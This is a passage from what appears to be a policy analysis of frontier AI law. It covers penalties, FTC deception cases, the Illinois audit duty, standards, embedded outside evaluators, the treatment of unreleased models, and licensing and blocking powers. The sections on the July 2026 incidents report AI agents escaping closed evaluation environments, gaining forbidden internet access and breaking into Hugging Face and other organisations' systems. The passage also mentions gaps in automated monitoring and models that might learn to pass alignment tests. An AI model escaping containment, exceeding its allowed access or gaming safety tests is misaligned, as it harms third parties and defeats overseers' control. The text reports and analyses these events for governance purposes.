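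New York's maximum penalty, which applies only to large developers, is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. The act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

These sums are tiny beside the revenue of the companies concerned. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). California's maximum penalty works out as:

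$1 million ÷ $17 billion ≈ 0.006% of one quarter's revenue

The maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. A prosecutor could allege several violations at once, but even a hundred maximum penalties would total 0.6% of the quarter's revenue.

Article 101 of the EU act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that matched Anthropic's third-quarter rate for a full year would have a turnover of $68 billion and face a maximum fine of about $2 billion, some two thousand times the Californian maximum for a single violation. The American penalties can work only if developers fear the publicity of a lawsuit, or what an injured person's lawyer might do with the findings, more than the fine.

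### Published promises and consumer law

A developer's public statements can bind it even where no AI statute applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

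If our developer advertises that independent experts test every model before release, then skips the tests to meet a launch date, the false claim can be illegal even though no federal law required the tests. The FTC does not have to show that the model was dangerous. A first case usually ends in an order to stop, with large penalties if the company breaks it. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

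On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and that it planned to make executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, which reported that the investigation began in the summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit, and they do not establish that either company broke the law.

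The request for marketing materials suggests that a deception case might compare what the companies told customers with their incident records. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

Consumer law fits some safety promises better than others. Parents choosing a chatbot for a child plausibly care whether the company's claims about child safety are true. It is harder to show that a subscriber relied on what a company's safety framework said about biological weapons. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this difficulty by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not any consumer read them. Both exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

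The same reasoning could apply to voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed an accord at the White House, promising robust internal controls and an independent external auditor. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). If a signatory falsely told customers that it was keeping these promises, the FTC could argue that the claim was deceptive.

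### Who sets the standard

The case for disclosure is that governments know much less about the risks than developers do. Reports on tests and incidents let officials learn what can go wrong before they write detailed rules that might be mistaken. The legislature's findings for SB 53 noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* links the law to the principle of "trust, but verify", which came from a group of experts convened by Governor Newsom. Developers could quietly ignore their own safety plans before SB 53, but doing so is now a violation.

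Critics reply that developers write their own plans. The law firm Fisher Phillips says SB 53 has "no rigid testing regime", and the statute sets no maximum level of risk. The law also penalises developers for breaking their commitments, which gives them a reason to make vaguer ones. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to stop work when a model passes a specific test.

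Developers can also change the plan. California gives them 30 days to publish a material modification, so a developer could relax a threshold, release a model under the new version the next day and explain the change weeks later. It would still have to publish its risk assessments with the model, and reporters and rivals would notice the change. That could deter a company that values its reputation, but a company may care less about its reputation when a competitor is about to release a better model.

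Evidence on the quality of the frameworks supports the critics. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate. The study measured good practice rather than compliance with SB 53. A framework with a low score could still satisfy the statute, which requires a developer to describe its approach but does not require the approach to be good.

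The Code partly answers this objection. Its signatories also choose their own limits, but they must justify them to the AI Office, and their frameworks must be "state-of-the-art". The AI Office can therefore hold each company to an outside standard. If one developer adopts a better safeguard, the office can ask the others why they haven't. This takes expert staff, and the chairs of the drafting group wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit. They warned that slow hiring and uncompetitive pay would send the best candidates elsewhere. New York's office can raise its demands over time because it can write further reporting rules and charge developers for its costs. California has no comparable rule-making power over frameworks, so its legislature would have to tighten the standard itself or, as Illinois has done, require an outside auditor to check the developer's work.

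## Outside audits and technical standards

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that some duties, including the audit, begin only in 2028. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the delay gives the field about a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law requires.

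Most of the Illinois act follows the Californian and New York template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As in New York, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and large developers must file a disclosure statement. In Illinois, they file it every year with the state's emergency management agency. The act also bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

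### How the Illinois audit works

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but no state body licenses auditors or approves the developer's choice. US securities law is stricter with accountants who audit listed companies. It bars them from selling most consulting services to those companies and requires the lead partner to step aside after five years. The Illinois act has neither rule, though the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest in its report.

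The auditor can see all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The act doesn't specify whether the auditor may run its own tests on a model or interview engineers.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The auditor verifies compliance with the section of the act on safety frameworks and transparency reports. Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every model before release, but the developer skips the test for one model. The auditor must report any material deviation, explain it and recommend improvements. If the framework never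 promised outside tests, skipping them isn't a deviation, even if the model is dangerous. Incident reports fall under a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer filed them on time.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act still lets the developer redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. It also exempts any unredacted audit report held by the state from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some, although the act gives officials no clear right to do so.

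An unfavorable audit has no automatic consequence under the act, and neither the auditor nor the agency can halt a release. The attorney general can sue a developer that broke its own framework, and the audit report would help show the breach. The maximum penalties are the same as in New York. An injured person's lawyer might also use the report as evidence that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

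### Audit duties in other laws

California and New York both considered requiring audits. CSIS reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act included an audit requirement, which legislators removed after fierce opposition. California's legislature added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before final passage. Both laws now require large developers only to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Michigan's pending bill, HB 4668, still includes an audit requirement.

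The EU's AI Act requires evaluation of models with systemic risk but lets developers do it themselves. The Code of Practice commits signatories to using independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip external evaluation if its model is about as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". Industry groups objected that the commitment went beyond the act.

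An evaluator under the Code tests the model, while an Illinois auditor examines the company's compliance, so the European check is a more direct test of whether a model is dangerous. But the second exception is worrying because qualified evaluators are scarce, and a shortage would excuse signatories from outside evaluation just when many new models need it. The act partly remedies this by letting the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

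### How technical standards acquire legal force

Auditors need criteria for judging a company, such as the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors use. The Illinois act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these contain little guidance on how to judge a frontier developer's safety work. Technical standards could provide those criteria. Standards bodies usually write them as voluntary documents, which gain legal force when a law attaches consequences to following them.

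The EU turns legal requirements into technical specifications through *harmonised standards*, which the European Commission asks a recognised standards body to write. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a *presumption of conformity*. Regulators must then assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

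Article 40 of the AI Act extends this presumption to general-purpose models, but in 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC only for standards on high-risk systems. They missed their original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, including skipping a final vote on some drafts. The delay was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules. Developers of frontier models have only the Code of Practice, which does not carry this presumption.

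The best-known international standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI, with written policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular improvement. An accredited firm can certify that a company has such a system, but the standard includes no test of whether a model can evade its developer's control or help someone make a pathogen.

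The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that does not regulate AI companies, is the main body that writes AI standards in the United States. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, but a state can give it legal weight. The AI law Texas enacted in 2025, for example, offers a defence to companies that discover their own violations through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's guidance for generative AI.

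SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law each require a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. The developer can choose which standards to adopt, but any it promises to follow become binding.

| Standard or guidance | Main subject | Legal effect | Does it address frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC's AI Act standards | High-risk systems | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission publishes the reference | No |
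| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Models with systemic risk | Signatories can use it to show compliance | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | None by itself | Only indirectly |
| NIST's framework and generative AI guidance | AI risks in general | A defence in Texas | Partly |
| NIST's draft guidance on misuse of foundation models | Weapons, cyberattacks and similar misuse | None by itself | Yes |

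NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the most technical work on frontier models. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. These tests could supply the methods a future standard would need.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 the two leading American developers invited in outside evaluators on privately negotiated terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up any right to veto their publications but can still demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can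 say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors later that month, which include giving the company time to fix problems before publication. Agreements with assessors followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

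This work is limited in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agreed, but welcomed the arrangements because OpenAI made them voluntarily.

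### What METR could establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much outsiders can check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The review appeared on 20 October but predated the new access terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

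Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than it would to outsiders who read only that version.

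The conclusion may therefore not hold for a more capable model. An earlier review had a similar weakness. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the risk was very low, but said it was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who must give an opinion before release does not have that evidence.

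By November, METR had much more information to work with. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them to remove details that might help competitors. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had described in October. METR was able to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

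Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In a companion review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. Disagreements like this could decide an audit in Illinois, because if a framework requires extra safeguards above a threshold, the auditor must decide whether the model has crossed it in order to judge compliance.

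Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model that scores well on alignment tests may just have learned to pass them. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence so that researchers can develop standards. This is a good argument for limiting what auditors certify, but a weaker one against auditing compliance, because auditors can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised.

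### Private verifiers and the safe harbour

Some proposals would have private bodies do much of the regulating. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed *regulatory markets*. A government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but could choose which. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

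California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 but not enacted, proposed voluntary certification of AI models. The original bill would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify models. A developer whose model was certified would have gained protection in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar exchange, in which developers would gain protection against tort claims when customers misuse their models.

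Supporters expect private verifiers to pay competitive salaries and update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Competition might also lead verifiers to find cheaper ways to reduce risk. With the safe harbour, developers have a reason to join voluntarily and know in advance what level of care will protect them in court.

But competition may favour undemanding verifiers. Suppose certification would save a developer $100 million a year in expected damages. One verifier requires precautions that cost $60 million, while another requires precautions that cost only $10 million. If both certificates bring the same legal protection, the developer saves $50 million by choosing the second.

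Evidence from another industry suggests that auditors' conflicts of interest are a serious concern. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually above it. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. Illinois has banned auditor pay that depends on the audit's result, but it has not adopted random assignment, central payment or routine rechecking.

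A government could try to revoke the licences of lax verifiers, but they are hard to identify because disasters are rare. If one verifier's clients had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's had a 1 in 500 chance, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99% for the first group and 98% for the second. The government would learn almost nothing from a clean record about which verifier was better. It would have to inspect their methods, which would require much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to supply.

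The safe harbour also affects people who never agreed to it. In the bookkeeping example, a certificate bought by the model's developer could block a claim against it by the supplier whose money the assistant took. If the certificate gave the developer a complete defence, the claim would fail even if the supplier could prove carelessness, whereas a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would let the supplier try to prove it. METR could establish little even with unusually good access, so at present a certificate could justify at most a presumption limited to the risks that the verifier tested.

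## Models that have not been released

Often only a developer's own staff can use its most capable model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI ran in-house for six months before releasing it to the public. Developers may also keep a model to themselves permanently, for instance to write code or help train its successors. But many legal duties begin only at release. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to third parties, and the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models once a developer places them on the market.

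An unreleased model can also be more dangerous than the version customers get, because developers often switch off safeguards to test the limits of what a model can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure, seen in one such test, can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

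### The July 2026 incidents

OpenAI ran that analysis after its agents left a closed environment in July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking ability, and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) explained that month that most of the intrusion came from agents running on a research model it never intended to release. Other agents, running on the already public GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

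The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three Claude models that each gained unauthorised access to a different organisation. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left a connection open. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

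| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | From about 10 July 2026 | The earliest in April 2026 |
| Victims | Hugging Face, and four accounts on other services | Three organisations that Anthropic did not name |
| Detection | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. An OpenAI alert on 19 July led the company to connect it to its own tests the next day | Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July. The two victims it first reached had noticed nothing |
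| Notice to victims | By 21 July | 27 July |
| Public disclosure | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 30 July |

OpenAI missed a chance to act sooner. One of its teams saw an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. The company's automated monitors covered many training runs but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

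### How the AI Act treats unreleased models

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with the software that lets someone use it. GPT-5.6 Sol is a model, and ChatGPT is a system. Under Article 2, the act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model or an AI system on the EU market, or that put a system into service in the EU.

*Placing on the market* means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. *Putting into service* means supplying a system for its first use, to a customer or for the company's own use. The second definition refers only to systems, so using a bare model in-house does not seem to count as putting it into service.

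Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. The act does not define this phrase, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which treats small-scale work under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at a product. On that reading, a model that researchers trained to study deception in the laboratory would be exempt, while one that a company used to speed up its commercial development would not.

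Other passages support wider coverage. The Code of Practice tells signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. The European Commission says that the act requires developers to evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. Once a developer releases a model, the Commission can therefore ask how it handled the risks before release. If the developer never releases the model, these duties apply only if in-house use counts as placing it on the market.

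Pistillo argues that the act can often apply to models that have not been released. The argument relies on recital 97, an explanatory passage that courts can use to interpret the act. Under this recital, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market. Staff usually work with a model through a coding agent or another system, so giving that agent to employees in the EU could bring the model under the act. Otherwise, Pistillo points out, the act might cover in-house systems built on weak models but exempt those built on the strongest.

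The best reply comes from the same recital, which exempts a developer from the duties for models when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this covers most in-house research, but it is hard to call that work inessential to a product if the model helps train the company's next commercial model.

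### Whether the act reaches the July incidents

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all the intrusions happened during testing and that some lawyers argue the research exemption therefore covers them. Even Pistillo's broad reading gives the companies some support. It treats Article 2(8) as covering everything before a model's first deployment, inside or outside the company, and a model still under evaluation may not yet have been deployed.

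The case for coverage is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Article 2(8) exempts only testing that precedes release and OpenAI had already released Sol. OpenAI might answer that it was testing an unreleased version with weaker safeguards. But the Code's duties cover use of a model as well as its sale, so a developer cannot easily avoid them by changing the settings for a test. The same reasoning would apply to any Claude model that was on the EU market at the time of its intrusion.

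The exception for real-world testing probably does not apply, even though the agents acted on real companies' systems. The act defines such testing as something a developer does outside a laboratory or simulation in order to gather data, and both companies believed that their test environments were closed.

People familiar with the Commission's plans suggest another theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's case would be strongest if it could tie that failure to a model on the market. For the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, the text favours OpenAI unless its staff were already using the model for other work. Even then, it is unclear whether use by staff outside Europe would count.

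If the act does apply, the incidents were probably reportable under the Code as serious cybersecurity breaches. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission before going public, though this may not have been a formal incident report. Tort law separately determines who must pay for the victims' losses, and it applies whether or not the developer has released the model.

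### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after the intrusions. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for a breach that ended before that date, but the Commission could reply that the duty was already binding.

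The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

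On 9 October, Virkkunen told the act's scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In a Dublin speech the same day, Virkkunen said that the office had "started enforcing these rules". Stanciuc says the office sent its information requests to the two companies in October, so these may have been a second round.

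On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies. The investigations could open in December, although the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc's account of 6 December does not report that proceedings had opened. If the Commission finds a breach, it could fine each company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

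The Commission has also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. If they did, it would be easier to justify a case against two American companies over tests they ran for their own purposes, though this would not determine whether the research exemption applies.

The AI Office has few people for such a case. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its safety team, and that the Commission had proposed 38 more for enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged early use of the new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. A case limited to models already on sale would be easier to win, but it would leave open whether the act covers models used only inside the company.

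### The incidents under state law

SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and internal-use risk summaries do not depend on whether a model has been released to the market. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal for these summaries and for incident reports, which members of the public can also submit.

The act does not define "internal use", so it is unclear whether the summaries must cover tests like OpenAI's. The duty also covers only assessments that the developer has carried out. A developer that never assessed what might happen if a test environment failed would have nothing to summarise, although its framework might still be deficient.

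The July incidents also fit poorly within California's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody reported a death, an injury, or damage close to $1 billion. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

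The exclusion may be narrower than that. It covers deception of the developer in a test designed to elicit such deception, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI could still argue that its agents evaded controls without deceiving anyone, or that the incident did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The second argument would be awkward for OpenAI because it called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. The incidents were probably not reportable, but this is less certain than press accounts suggest.

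OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. This statement does not establish whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, and the state keeps such reports confidential. Even without a duty to report, OpenAI could have breached the act if these evaluations lacked monitoring that it had promised in its framework.

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force in July 2026, so neither company had to report to the state. If it had been in force, the same uncertainty over deception would have applied, because the act uses California's definition of an incident.

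### Proposals to close the gap

On 22 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to cover the monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. According to Goryachev, it also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These changes would impose safeguards at the stage where both companies' controls failed, but would not necessarily require developers to report further failures to anyone.

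In the EU, legislators could amend the AI Act so that its duties for models begin with training or first internal use. Officials can already learn of some models before release, because developers must send notices about the systemic-risk threshold. Under Pistillo's reading of recital 97, the Act would cover many in-house models without an amendment, but developers would not know whether that reading was correct until a court ruled on it.

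Near-miss reporting would inform outsiders about failures that caused little harm, which they might otherwise never hear about. KQED notes that no law requires companies to disclose these incidents publicly, whereas California requires them to disclose data breaches. As of KQED's July report, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, but others may have had failures they did not disclose.

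The July incidents are good evidence for sharing such reports. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found intrusions dating back to April, which at least two of the three victims had not noticed. A rule requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system would have covered all of these incidents. To catch the warning signs that OpenAI saw in May, the rule would also have to cover models that evade restrictions without harming an outsider.

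One objection to reporting on unreleased models is that the reports may contain trade secrets or describe unfixed security flaws. In California, officials must "strongly consider" these risks before passing incident reports to the legislature or the governor, according to the statutory text published by CounselStack. CalMatters (2025) notes that even those readers may receive redacted versions. This secrecy protects developers, but it also prevents them from learning from each other's mistakes in time. Anthropic acted within two days of a detailed public disclosure, while California's anonymised summaries will appear only once a year.

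*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish models or code alongside their papers could face duties that they lack the time, money and expertise to meet. This is a strong objection to regulating all research, but it has little force against a rule limited to models above the systemic-risk threshold, because few universities could afford to train them.

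A reporting duty could also discourage the large developers from running dangerous tests, since a company that tests less has fewer failures to report. Limiting the duty to cases where a model reaches the internet without permission or enters another organisation's systems would reduce that problem, because a developer that kept its test environment closed would not have to report every bad result.

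## Licences and government power to stop a model

None of the American state laws on frontier models lets an official stop a developer from training or releasing a model because it is dangerous. A government could hold four such powers. A *licence before training* requires a developer to get permission before building a model. *Approval before release* lets the developer build the model but not sell or publish it until an official agrees. Under a *blocking power*, release is lawful unless the government intervenes against a particular model. An *emergency stop* lets officials halt a model already in use and hear the company's case afterwards.

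Under a licensing system, a company must show that its model is safe enough, while a government that wants to block a model must show that it is too dangerous. The evidence on frontier models is poor, so who bears the burden of proof can decide the outcome.

| Power | Example | Who decides | Evidence | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before training | Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023 outline, never enacted) | A new oversight body | The developer's programmes for testing and managing risk | None given | None given |
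| Approval before release | China's filing system (in force) | Cyberspace Administration of China | The developer's security assessment and officials' own tests | None in the 2023 measures | Ordinary administrative law |
| Block on one model | EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | The developer's documents and the Commission's evaluation | None, but the developer normally has at least 10 working days to respond | EU courts |
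| Block on one model | Senate negotiators' draft (unpublished) | Federal government, details undecided | In dispute | Undecided | Federal court |
| Emergency stop | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Department of Homeland Security | An emergency such as loss of control | Daily fines until the company complies | Federal court, under general administrative law |

### The licensing idea from 2023 to 2025

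Congress enacted none of the early licensing proposals. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

In July 2023 Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building, and ways to enforce the standards. The strongest enforcement option was to require a licence to deploy a model, and possibly another to train it. California, New York and the EU now require safety frameworks and incident reports that resemble the paper's milder proposals, but none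 of them has adopted the licence.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a framework under which an independent body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To hold a licence, companies would have to test models before deployment and report incidents. The framework remained an outline. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney introduced S. 5616, which proposed an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. The bill died when that Congress ended two weeks later.

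Hawley and Blumenthal followed up in September 2025 with a narrower bill, S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would require anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers who deployed a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

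The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could do badly on every test and still release its model. It does require the energy secretary to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements, to Congress within 360 days. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from MIRI, a research institute that fears superintelligence could cause human extinction, praised the bill for keeping even nationalisation as an option. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law.

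### The 2026 proposals in Congress

Interest in stopping models revived in 2026, mostly as powers over individual models. In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that developers of the most advanced models would owe a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also displace some state laws.

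As part of the duty of care, the senators considered letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that they had not decided who would test the models. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do it.

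Court review also raises the question of whether the block stays in force while the case proceeds. Leaving it in force could keep a safe model off the market for months if the order was a mistake. Suspending it could let a dangerous model reach the public before the judge rules, and winning the case would then be of little use to the government. A short statutory deadline for the court to rule would reduce both problems.

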